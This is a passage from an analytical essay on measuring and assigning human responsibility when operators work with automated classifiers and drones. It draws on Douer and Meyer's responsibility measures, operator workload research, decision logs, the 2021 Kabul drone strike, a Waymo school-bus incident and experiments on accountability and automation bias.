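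A higher score can also come with worse performance. The overcautious machine nearly doubled the students' share, from 43% to 85%, but halved their combined sensitivity, from 2.0 to 1.0. A supplier could therefore give operators more influence over a weapon by tuning its classifier badly.

The students also rated their own contribution after using each machine. The average ratings correlated at 0.94 with the measured shares, again across six pairs. Douer and Meyer call these ratings subjective responsibility, but the questions were about how much the students had used the machine, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. A student could answer all of them accurately without feeling accountable for a mistake.

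Only one question used the word "responsible", and it was about other people. Students rated, from 1 to 7, whether a human aided by the machine "remains responsible for the classification process". The averages ranged from 4.3 to 5.9 in the first experiment, while those for their own contribution ranged from 2.5 to 4.9. Douer and Meyer adjusted for the different questions and concluded that students judged others much as they judged themselves. Alternatively, students may have thought that a person remains responsible for a decision even if a machine did most of the work, which is roughly what role responsibility means.

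The students' ratings of their own contribution depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed. If this is also true of weapons, a supplier who exaggerates a classifier's accuracy could make operators feel that they contribute less, even if their decisions don't change.

### Coin flips and careful checks

An operator who ignores the machine and flips a coin scores 1, the maximum, because the outcome depends entirely on her and the coin, even though acting this way is irresponsible. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict what she will do.

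The score is most misleading for a careful operator with an accurate machine. Suppose the machine makes one mistake in a thousand cases, and she checks every case and catches every mistake. She follows the machine 99.9% of the time and scores about 0.01. A colleague who approves everything without looking scores 0, which is almost the same, even though only the careful operator would save the three men at the drilling rig.

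The result also depends on which cases the analyst counts. For example, a drone might scan a thousand vehicles and show its operator the ten it classifies as targets. She approves eight attacks and refuses two. If the analyst counts only those ten cases, her share is 1, because the machine's output was "target" every time and so doesn't help predict which attacks she will refuse. If the analyst counts all thousand vehicles, her share is 0.11, because the machine settled the other 990 without her. Both calculations are correct, so an army could publish the first to show that its operators were in charge, and a lawyer defending an operator could use the second to argue that the machine decided most of the outcome.

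The score therefore measures how much, on average, an operator's choices vary independently of the machine. It does not measure blame or show whether she would have stopped a particular error.

### Judging a single decision

In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), Douer and Meyer accept that nobody can calculate the average measure from one past event, because entropy describes how often things happen. They propose two other numbers for an inquiry into one decision.

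The first number is the person's share of the information behind the decision. An investigator works out the probabilities from the machine's information alone, from the person's own information alone, and from both combined. The closer the combined probabilities are to the person's own, compared with the machine's, the larger the person's share. The second number measures how reasonable the action was, given everything the person knew. It is 1 for the action with the best expected result and falls towards 0 for worse ones.

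In their example, an alarm goes off. The alarm alone implies a 72% chance that the danger is real, but the person has seen strong evidence that it is not, which alone would put the chance at 1%. Combining the two gives 8%, so the person ignores the alarm. The danger turns out to be real. The person supplied 79% of the information. The decision scores 1 for reasonableness, because someone who decides correctly in such cases will still be wrong 8% of the time.

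This is closer to what an inquiry needs, because it distinguishes a large contribution from a bad decision. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado probably contributed very little of the information, since nearly all of it came from their equipment.

However, an investigator would have to put a value on every outcome, including the deaths, and the score depends on the units chosen. An action worth one point less than the best one scores 0.37. If the investigator counted the same difference as ten points, the action would score almost zero.

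More seriously, the reasonableness score takes the operator's information as given. An operator who never looks at the video has little reason to doubt the machine, so approving its target may look reasonable. The knowledge condition for moral responsibility is stricter because it also covers what she could have found out.

### Zero responsibility in a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) compares the operator's calculated share of responsibility with the opinions of staff at an Israeli cheese factory. Sensors there detect when a milk tank is empty, and the control-room operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor on one of the 30 tanks fails and shows a full tank as empty. If the operator acts on that reading, the detergent ruins the milk.

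The alerts are right 99.975% of the time, while operators' own guesses about whether a tank is empty are right only about 90% of the time. Ruining a tank costs 5,040 shekels on average, and climbing up to check a tank that turns out to be empty costs 750 shekels in lost production. Even when an operator suspects a false alert, there is a 99.8% chance that the tank is empty, so it is cheaper on average to press the button every time. An operator who does this adds nothing to the machine's output, so their share is zero.

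The researchers asked five people about an operator who did this and lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator they interviewed thought the operator in the scenario had little responsibility. The shift supervisor and two managers thought he was fully responsible, and the production worker's view was similar to theirs. In another scenario, the operator suspected a false alert, went to check and found the tank empty. The supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker held him responsible for the delay.

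Five people are only anecdotal evidence, as Douer and colleagues acknowledge, but they show how an operator can become a moral crumple zone without anyone intending it. The supervisor did have a reason to blame the operator, who could have called him and learned that he had filled the tank half an hour earlier. But the operator had no particular reason to doubt the alert, and false alerts are so rare that calling to check every alert would save only about 1.3 shekels per alert. It would be better for the software to compare each alert with the time the tank was last filled. A tank normally lasts four hours, so an "empty" signal after half an hour is almost certainly wrong.

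### Twenty drones, one operator

The dairy operator at least had time to check. Suppose one person supervises twenty drones, and each raises an alert every five minutes. An alert then arrives every fifteen seconds on average, so she has that long for each if she does nothing else. But the alerts won't arrive evenly. If they come at random and each takes her ten seconds to handle, an alert will wait ten seconds on average before she gets to it. If each takes fourteen seconds, the average wait is more than a minute and a half.

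The effect on her influence can be large even if she works just as carefully. Suppose half the alerts are labeled "target" and half "not a target", as in the first example, and a proper check takes her a minute. She overrules the machine in one of every five cases she checks, and follows it whenever she has no time to check.

| Drones | Time available per alert | Alerts she can check | Machine followed | Her share |
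|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 seconds | All | 80% | 0.72 |
| 20 | 15 seconds | 1 in 4 | 95% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 3 seconds | 1 in 20 | 99% | 0.08 |

Her skill, her authority and the approve button are the same in every row. Only the number of drones has changed.

Engineers often estimate how many robots one person can manage using *fan-out*. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents an interface for supervising groups of drones, explains that fan-out depends on activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form, it is activity time (how long a robot can work by itself) divided by interaction time (how long the operator must spend on it). If a drone can work by itself for five minutes and needs fifteen seconds of the operator's time, the fan-out is twenty. That is how many drones the operator can keep busy, but fifteen seconds may only be enough time to press a button, not to decide whether a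 man is carrying a rifle or a spade.

Field tests suggest much larger groups are physically possible. *GURU* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Adams and others in which one person supervised 100 robots, although the measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. By comparison, American civil rules require a waiver for one person to fly more than one small drone at a time.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) describes two online experiments with a total of 34 people. Participants watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to report its colour and rate their mental workload. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but people tended to rate their workload higher after a small reduction than when the number stayed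 the same. Accuracy fell when the number rose by eight or more and improved when it dropped by that much.

The samples were small, and spotting a missing drone is very different from deciding whether to attack. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could do most such monitoring. Still, the results suggest that limiting the average number of drones isn't enough. An operator who takes over eight more from a colleague may be least reliable in the first few seconds, and one of those drones could raise an alert just then.

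Better interfaces may help a little. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, found that people monitoring automated ground and aerial vehicles rated their situational awareness higher when warnings came through touch as well as sight, without a higher workload. However, people can overestimate their own awareness.

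Another approach is to give the operator fewer, larger decisions. In *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype for rescue work and site security. The operator says what she wants in ordinary language, software turns this into drone tasks, and she previews and approves them before they begin. She can also take control of a single drone. Merritt and colleagues warn that larger fleets can create "ambiguous responsibility for who approved what", and that strong alerts can make operators lose sight of the wider situation.

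Approving a plan gives the operator time to think, which suits a search for a missing hiker better than it suits the use of weapons. If the sergeant approves a plan for twenty munitions to search a valley, she has made a considered decision about the valley but hasn't decided anything about the vehicles in it. Like the commander who knows his weapon's failure rate, she could fairly be held responsible for sending the munitions there, but not for each attack as if she had chosen the target.

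### Matching the feeling to the influence

A designer could calculate the operator's likely share of the outcome before building anything. If that share is close to zero, a more prominent approve button will not raise it. The operator needs something the machine lacks, such as a separate sensor, a report from someone on the ground, or more time. Without any of these, her responsibility for identifying targets would exceed her ability to identify them, so someone else should take on that responsibility.

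For systems in use, Douer and Meyer suggest giving operators continuous feedback on the machine's performance, their own performance and their share of the outcome. This would help correct people's tendency to judge their contribution by how good the machine seems. But the share should not appear on its own, because the careful operator who catches every mistake would see a score of 0.01 and might conclude that her checks were pointless.

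The operator would learn more from tests with planted errors. In a simulator, the army could have the machine misclassify ten harmless vehicles as hostile among several hundred correct decisions, with the usual number of drones and time for each alert. If she stops nine of the ten attacks, she has good reason to feel responsible for catching errors in real missions, even if she rarely overrules the machine. The test should also count the correct decisions she overrules, because otherwise an operator who refused everything would get a perfect score.

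If the operator stops only one of the ten, a designer who makes her feel more responsible will mostly make her feel guilty. She still controls some things, such as whether she reports a fault or says she has too many drones to watch, and her instructions should say she is responsible for these. Whether anyone checks a given alert depends mainly on how many drones she has. Whoever assigned her twenty drones should see her test results and be responsible for that number.

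## Can records show who was responsible?

An inquiry can hold a commander responsible for the number of drones he assigned only if someone recorded it. The telemetry that Sparrow wanted these systems to record usually covers what the machine did, such as its position, speed and state. But whether a person is to blame depends on what they knew and could do, so investigators also need a record of what the operator saw and when, which options she had, what the software recommended, which version was running, who had authority to decide, what that person ordered, and whether the link was working.

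### Fifty-four seconds

Suppose a drone is watching a pickup truck outside a farmhouse. Its operator controls it by satellite, so she sees everything two seconds late. Software on the aircraft marks possible targets, and she may approve an attack once a major has cleared it. A missile destroys the truck and kills a boy and the driver, who was a farmer. An investigator then opens the log.

| Time | Entry | Question it answers |
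|---|---|---|
| 14:06:10 | Software version 4.2 labels the truck "hostile", 91% confidence | What did the machine recommend? |
| 14:06:12 | The label appears on the operator's screen | What did she see, and when? |
| 14:06:20 | "Approve" and "reject" are available, but "request second camera" is greyed out | What else could she have done? |
| 14:06:31 | The major, by voice: "Cleared to engage if no civilians are present" | Who had authority, and what did he order? |
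| 14:06:38 | The operator presses "approve" | Who started the attack? |
| 14:06:40 | The aircraft releases the missile | Did the machine do as she ordered? |
| 14:06:52 | The aircraft's camera picks up a boy beside the truck | Was he visible before impact? |
| 14:06:53 | The control station loses the link | Could she still intervene? |
| 14:06:58 | The operator presses "divert" and the aircraft does not respond | Did she try to? |
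| 14:07:04 | Impact | When did they die? |

The aircraft's own recording shows the boy twelve seconds before impact, but he never appeared on the operator's screen, because her picture ran two seconds late and the link failed one second after he came into view. An investigator with only that recording would wrongly conclude that she had time to divert the missile. The control station therefore has to keep its own copy of what it displayed.

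The clocks also have to agree. If the station's clock were three seconds fast, it would log the lost link at 14:06:56, and the boy would seem to have been on her screen for two seconds. A careful investigator could catch the error, because the missile would also seem to have launched before she approved it.

The record of the lost link shows that the operator could not have changed the outcome in the last eleven seconds. Such a record could have helped the remote pilot who lay awake over the dead labourer. The record also gives the investigator reason to ask who decided what the missile should do when the link fails.

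No entry shows why she pressed "divert" when she had not seen the boy. She may have had doubts about the truck, or she may have been following a drill for lost links. The log also doesn't show how she understood the major's order. She may have taken "if no civilians are present" as an instruction to check, or as a sign that he already had. The seven seconds between his order and her approval gave her time to look around the yard, but the log cannot show whether she did. Even if it could, someone would still have to judge whether seven seconds was enough.

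Other answers are in records from outside those 54 seconds: the test results for version 4.2, the order that gave the major his authority, and the schedule that had the second camera elsewhere. A recorder on the aircraft will not hold these, so the supplier and the army have to keep them. The log has to include the names and version numbers an investigator needs to find them.

### Recorders in drones, cars and robots

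The autopilots on many civilian drones already record position, battery level, flight mode and the pilot's stick movements, so investigators can often distinguish a pilot's mistake from a motor failure. But the owner usually holds the log file and can delete it.

Remote identification works more like a number plate. In the United States, most drones that require registration must broadcast an identifier, their position and speed, and the time. Drones with the equipment built in also broadcast the position of the control station, so a police officer with a receiver can find the pilot. Anyone nearby can pick up the signal, but only the authorities can match the identifier to a registered owner. The broadcasts are a good way to find a person quickly, but they don't show what that person saw or decided, and the rule does not require anyone to store them. An army at war would also probably not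 want to broadcast its pilots' positions.

Cars have two kinds of recorder. An event data recorder saves speed, braking and similar data around a crash. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping and applies in the EU and Japan among other places, also requires a log of whether the person or the car was driving. The car must record each time the automation switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre, along with the time and the software version. The log should settle most arguments about who was in control, but it can't show whether a driver who took over understood why the car had asked.

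In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on the aircraft flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for using the box in social robots, which interact with people. The box is a device or software module that securely records the robot's sensor data, actions and control decisions so that people can investigate accidents and near misses. An army that adapted the standard for a remotely operated weapon would need a second box at the operator's console.

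Such recorders have limited memory and overwrite their oldest data. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. The remote pilot decided to fly over houses an hour before he lost the link, so a flight recorder would still hold that decision, but a 30-second recorder would have overwritten it. Both would probably have lost the contract programmer's change to the sentry robot, so his company needs a history of its code in which every programmer has a separate login. The paper also recommends that the recorder store the high-level decisions of the robot's AI.

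### What the rules require

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, including that its systems should be "traceable". This principle mostly concerns understanding. It requires that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", including its development and operation, and that methods, data sources and documentation be open to audit. This would help an investigator find out why version 4.2 mislabelled the truck. But the principle does not expressly require a copy of the operator's screen or a name beside each approval, so a weapon could satisfy it and still lack traceability in Sparrow's sense.

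The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and suppliers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is short for an inquiry into responsibility, unless someone preserves the data for longer. Prosecutors took more than two years to charge the safety driver in Tempe.

The Act sets detailed requirements for the contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a police list. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the software searched, which input produced a match, and which people verified the result. People investigating a drone strike would want much the same information, but the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It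 also leaves civilian drones and cars mainly to their own safety laws.

The logging duties are not yet in force, even for the systems they cover. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

In the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul, killing three men and seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and American intelligence indicated that more attacks were imminent.

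The case is a good test of records because the investigators had so many. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, and his team reviewed the communications of the people who carried out the strike and the data and intelligence available to them. The Pentagon's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a short public summary of the classified report, states that the team also interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved.

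Investigators could reconstruct in some detail how the mistake developed. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a strike cell in Qatar that made a series of assumptions over eight hours while it tracked several vehicles at once. The cell was looking for a white Corolla, and the one Ahmadi was driving stopped at a place it associated with Islamic State. Someone there handed over a computer bag, which the airport bomber had also used. Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike* cites documents released later that show analysts took the size and careful handling of a package as signs of explosives, and the driver's "erratic route" as an attempt to avoid surveillance. Ahmadi had been running errands for his employer, including picking up a laptop.

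The cameras had recorded a real car, bag and package, but people misinterpreted them. Said thought that the intelligence had probably been sound, but that the cell had wrongly connected it to that particular house and car. A recording of the car could not have shown the analysts this mistake, and might have made them more confident.

A child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. CBS News quotes Said as saying that the operators "100% did not pick up on the child", and he added that the child was not completely obvious even to investigators who had plenty of time. The video can't prove that nobody saw the child. That claim depends on the word of people who had good reason to make it. They were probably telling the truth, but an investigator would also want to know whether anyone had the job of looking for children.

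The teams operating the drones could give the strike cell more context only through a secure chat. Chat leaves an excellent record because every message has a sender and a time. But a busy person can easily miss a message, so chat is a poor way to stop a strike. Designers who choose a channel because it is easy to log may make warnings less effective.

Said found no violation of law. He blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, which he called "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". That is a fair description of the problem of many hands. He recommended no discipline and left that decision to the chain of command.

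OPB's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021) reports that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked two generals, including Frank McKenzie, the head of Central Command, to review the findings. Neither recommended discipline, and Austin accepted their advice. A spokesman said that "there was not a strong enough case to be made for personal accountability" (Jefferson Public Radio, 2021). In September, McKenzie had said publicly that he was fully responsible for the strike.

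The decision is defensible for the analysts and the crew, because they sincerely believed the car was a threat, and people who share a mistaken belief for understandable reasons may deserve little blame. It is harder to defend for the organisation above them. Austin asked the commander who had accepted responsibility to advise him on whether anyone should face consequences. Outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was right, because the public summary does not show who decided what.

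The records of what happened after the strike are more damaging. Analysts reported within minutes that civilians might have died, and within three hours they concluded that at least three children had been killed, according to documents described by Common Dreams. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous", according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. A log of who had read the analysts' assessment, and when, could show whether it had reached him by then.

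### A driverless car and a school bus

The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives an unusually clear record of a mistake by a remote human. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus without crashing.

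The question, the answer and their order are on record, and the bus's cameras showed that the answer was wrong. But the preliminary report does not explain why the agent gave that answer. The lights may have been hard to see on the agent's screen, the agent may have had only a few seconds, or the agent may have pressed the wrong button. The Board was still working on the probable cause when it published the report.

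Anyone who read only that exchange would blame the agent, who could easily become a moral crumple zone. An investigator should also ask why the car, which had correctly stopped, would drive on after one mistaken word from someone hundreds of miles away. The Board cites a standard definition of remote assistance as information or advice. If the agent was only advising, the software still controlled whether the car moved, and Waymo's engineers had decided how much weight the advice would carry.

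Software versions may matter more than the agent. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update how they behave around school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that regulators opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said that every affected car had the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Records of the version each car was running would show whether the update had failed or had never reached the car. Disciplining only the agent would make little sense in either case.

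### What a key press proves

A log can more easily rule out understanding than establish it. If an operator approved ten targets in twelve seconds, the log is enough to show that she did not study them. A log showing that she took ten minutes would not establish that she studied them, because she may have been doing something else.

Investigators can fill some of the gaps in the records by interviewing the operator. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged an accident involving a volunteer wearing a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers investigated it by interviewing the wearer and witnesses and considering their testimony alongside data from an ethical black box. Operators' memories change, particularly once they know how a strike ended, so an army should interview them the same day and before they watch the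 recording.

The volunteer investigators had to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again, which suits a safety inquiry but does not establish who was responsible. The US Army's inquiry into an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in March 2026 had a similar limit. An official quoted in IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* said the inquiry concentrated on the facts, and that identifying misconduct would have required a different type of inquiry. Unless someone orders that other inquiry, even an excellent log will not lead to a responsible person.

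### Who gets to read the record

It matters who can use the record to trace responsibility. Commanders received Said's full report on the Kabul strike, while the public got the short summary. *Khan v. US Department of Defense*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes how Azmat Khan, a New York Times journalist, had to sue for Central Command's own investigation with help from the committee's lawyers. The 66 pages she obtained were partly blacked out, and she published her findings in January 2023, more than sixteen months after the strike.

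On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The site had once been part of a military compound. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry, reports that an analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The warning was therefore on record for almost seven years without reaching the people who needed it.

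The officials said the inquiry had been almost complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to delay the report's release until after the elections at the earliest. A UN fact-finding mission had meanwhile found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* points out that the mission's report is not binding.

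Armies have reasons for secrecy. A full video shows an enemy how much detail the cameras capture, and an intelligence source may be killed if his reports become public. But relatives who want to know who decided to fire, and why, don't need to know the camera's resolution. The British summary of the Tornado inquiry explained the accident without revealing much about the Patriot. An inspector outside the chain of command with full access could publish a timeline of decisions and say whether anything withheld would change it.

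Legislators can also set a deadline. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. But this would not get the report to the families, and the Pentagon could delay it by not declaring it finished. Relatives who do receive a report may not learn much from it. The Army gave the families of the soldiers killed in Kuwait nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them entirely blank, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

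### When nobody can explain the software

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning in an ethical black box would let an investigator "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This is plausible for software that applies written rules, such as Arkin's governor, because the record could show which rule the robot applied. It is much less plausible for a neural network classifier, because nobody can read its internal states as reasons.

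Investigators can learn more by running the software again. If the army has kept version 4.2 and the pictures the software received, they can check that it still labels the truck "hostile", then alter the pictures one detail at a time. If removing a ladder from the roof changes the label, they have learned part of why the software made the mistake. They need the original pictures, because compression may have removed the detail that mattered. Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 670 gigabytes an hour, so a recorder would probably keep it only for the seconds around each recommendation.

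People's responsibility often depends more on what they expected of the software than on how it works. In the Minab case, some Central Command staff had expected Maven, the software they used to prepare targets, to flag stale intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. A page stating which checks Maven performed, signed by Palantir and Central Command before the war, might have settled that disagreement, whereas even a perfect record of the software's internal states would not have settled it.

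### People who know they are being recorded

Operators and commanders who expect an investigator to read the log may start writing for the investigator. A commander can ask his lawyer a question in the chat mainly to get the answer on file. An analyst can add "possibly" to every report, which protects her but makes the word useless. People can also voice their real doubts in the corridor, where nothing is recorded. And an operator who worries about how a decision will look later may follow the software, because only an override stands out in the log.

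An army can reduce that last temptation by recording approvals in as much detail as overrides and reviewing a random sample of missions in which nothing went wrong. An operator who approves everything without looking would then attract attention too.

Aviation has dealt with the wider problem by limiting what people can do with the evidence. The NTSB may publish relevant parts of a cockpit transcript but not the voice recording, and US law bars the use of the Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. The US Air Force often runs two investigations after a serious accident. One is for safety and can promise witnesses confidentiality, while the other gathers evidence that courts and commanders may use.

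This arrangement makes Sparrow's standard harder to meet, because an operator's most candid account of what she understood may go to investigators who cannot use it against anyone. That is probably acceptable for honest mistakes, since the next crew gains more from her candour than the public would from her reprimand, but it would be unacceptable for a suspected war crime, where the law requires someone to answer for the deaths. Commanders therefore have to decide early which kind of case they have, and a commander whose own orders are in the log should not make that decision.

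## Does feeling responsible improve conduct, and what does it cost operators?

Operators who expect an investigator to read the log may write it with the investigator in mind, but they may also check more carefully before they fire. Sparrow's standard similarly assumes that people who feel responsible make better choices. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested a related idea by telling some people that they will have to justify their actions and then counting their mistakes.

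### Students in a flight simulator

Several of these experiments used a simple flight task. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, shows how often people make mistakes in this task when a computer helps them. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when something happened. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

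The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.4 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.2. Psychologists call these misses omission errors. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times on average. These are commission errors, and nearly a quarter of the students made all six. The aid still helped overall, because students who used it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

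Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a test of a possible remedy in 2000. Students did a similar flight task, and those who had to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation errors than students who had nothing to justify. Having to justify only their speed or how well they followed the target did not reduce these errors.

The students apparently put their effort into whatever they thought they would have to explain. If so, an army that judges operators mainly on how fast they respond to alerts shouldn't expect them to check targets more carefully.

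### Doctors and office workers with AI advisers

Recent experiments with AI suggest that telling people they are responsible may achieve little by itself. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 Chinese physicians ten written cases each. The physicians made a diagnosis, saw ChatGPT's conclusion and reasoning, and could revise their diagnosis if it differed from ChatGPT's.

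Liu and Wu divided the physicians into four groups of 24. One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third group saw reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed. The control group received none of these messages. The last column of the table compares how confident the physicians were with how often they were right, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match.

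| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Mismatch between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminders at disagreements | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy. Sharing responsibility equally may have made physicians less accurate, though that drop could be due to chance, and it clearly made their confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. The reminders helped considerably, but the mismatch of 0.040 looks too low. If Liu and Wu calculated it case by case, as they describe, these physicians must have had almost no confidence in any of their wrong answers.

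It is also unclear why the reminders worked, because Liu and Wu did not measure whether anyone felt more responsible. Physicians who saw the reminders were less inclined to take all the credit for their diagnoses, but so were those who shared responsibility equally, and that group did worst. Perhaps the reminders made people think again at a useful moment, like the reflection machine that questions operators before they act. An experiment could test this by giving one group the same prompt without mentioning responsibility.

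Reminders of this kind work only when the person and the software disagree. The physicians had committed themselves to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The sergeant who operates the loitering munition sees a target that the software has already chosen, so she may never form a different opinion. For the reminder to work, she would have to say what she thinks the object is before the screen shows the software's answer.

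Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking* (2026), studied office work in six experiments with a total of 1,370 people. In the first, participants reviewed four social media posts that an AI had supposedly written for a clothing shop. Two were accurate. The other two contradicted the client's instructions, one by saying that the shop was open all day and night and the other by offering free shipping on every order. Some participants read that they had to check everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, while the rest read that a basic check was enough.

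People who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, and complacent people were more likely to approve the two false posts. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, although Le and Kunz assigned the instructions at random, their analyses appear to use participants' own ratings of how accountable they were. A conscientious person might give a high rating and also check carefully, even if feeling accountable didn't cause the careful checking.

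In a later experiment about a refund request, the link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when the task was complicated and participants also had several other urgent jobs. An operator with twenty drones faces similar demands, so she may be most tempted to stop checking when she is busiest.

Le and Kunz also had participants handle a warranty claim after reading that their employer would evaluate either how well they followed its procedures or how the case turned out. More complacent participants were more inclined to trust the AI's mistaken letter when the employer evaluated procedure, but not when it evaluated results. Le and Kunz therefore recommend emphasising results.

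Older research points the other way. In a 1999 review of accountability studies, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people generally judge better when they expect to explain how they reached a decision than when they expect others to judge the outcome. The two findings may be compatible, because following a company's procedure differs from explaining one's reasoning. But judging an operator by results would be unfair when she could not have prevented a death, and it would excuse her if she approved a strike without looking and happened to be right. An army would do better to ask her what she checked and why that was enough.

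The design should also make checking easier. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. This result fits the warning by Jovchevski and colleagues against making operators write a long justification whenever they depart from the software's suggestion.

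### Answering to someone and feeling responsible

Nearly all these experiments vary whether people expect to answer to someone, which is not the same as feeling responsible. An operator may dread an interview with her colonel and still think that the computer killed the farmer, or she may feel fully responsible for a strike that nobody will ever ask about. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) draws a related distinction between a responsibility, which is an obligation, and accountability, which is being ready to explain what one did.

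Wilkins had 40 people play a game in which they shared resources with a computer agent. He told half of them that an interview would follow, and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, so the prospect of an interview apparently changed what people did. But they did not differ significantly when they rated how prepared they were to justify their decisions, which was his measure of how accountable they felt. With only 40 people and an untested rating question, he could easily have missed a real difference in that feeling.

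The best evidence about feeling responsible comes from *Automation Bias* (1998), in which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator with automation that sometimes failed. Telling pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. An earlier paper from the same group, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), also focuses on people who perceived themselves as accountable.

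Sparrow would hope for this result, but it is a correlation that the researchers looked for after the experiment. Being careful may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. If so, an airline could benefit from hiring careful pilots, but not necessarily from trying to make other pilots feel accountable. It is easier to explain why the instructions had no effect. Airline pilots already know that they will have to answer for a crash, so one more interview adds little. Drone operators may react more like these pilots than like students.

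*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports the experiment closest in subject to weapons use. In a simulation, 52 undergraduates identified friends and enemies with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for what they did. This result is encouraging because a new classifier may be less reliable in the field than in testing.

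Nobody knows how long such effects last. Wilkins points out that most of the experiments were short, whereas an operator may work the same console for years. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026) registers an experiment, due to run until December 2027, that tests whether accountability for an AI's errors changes how much people rely on its forecasts.

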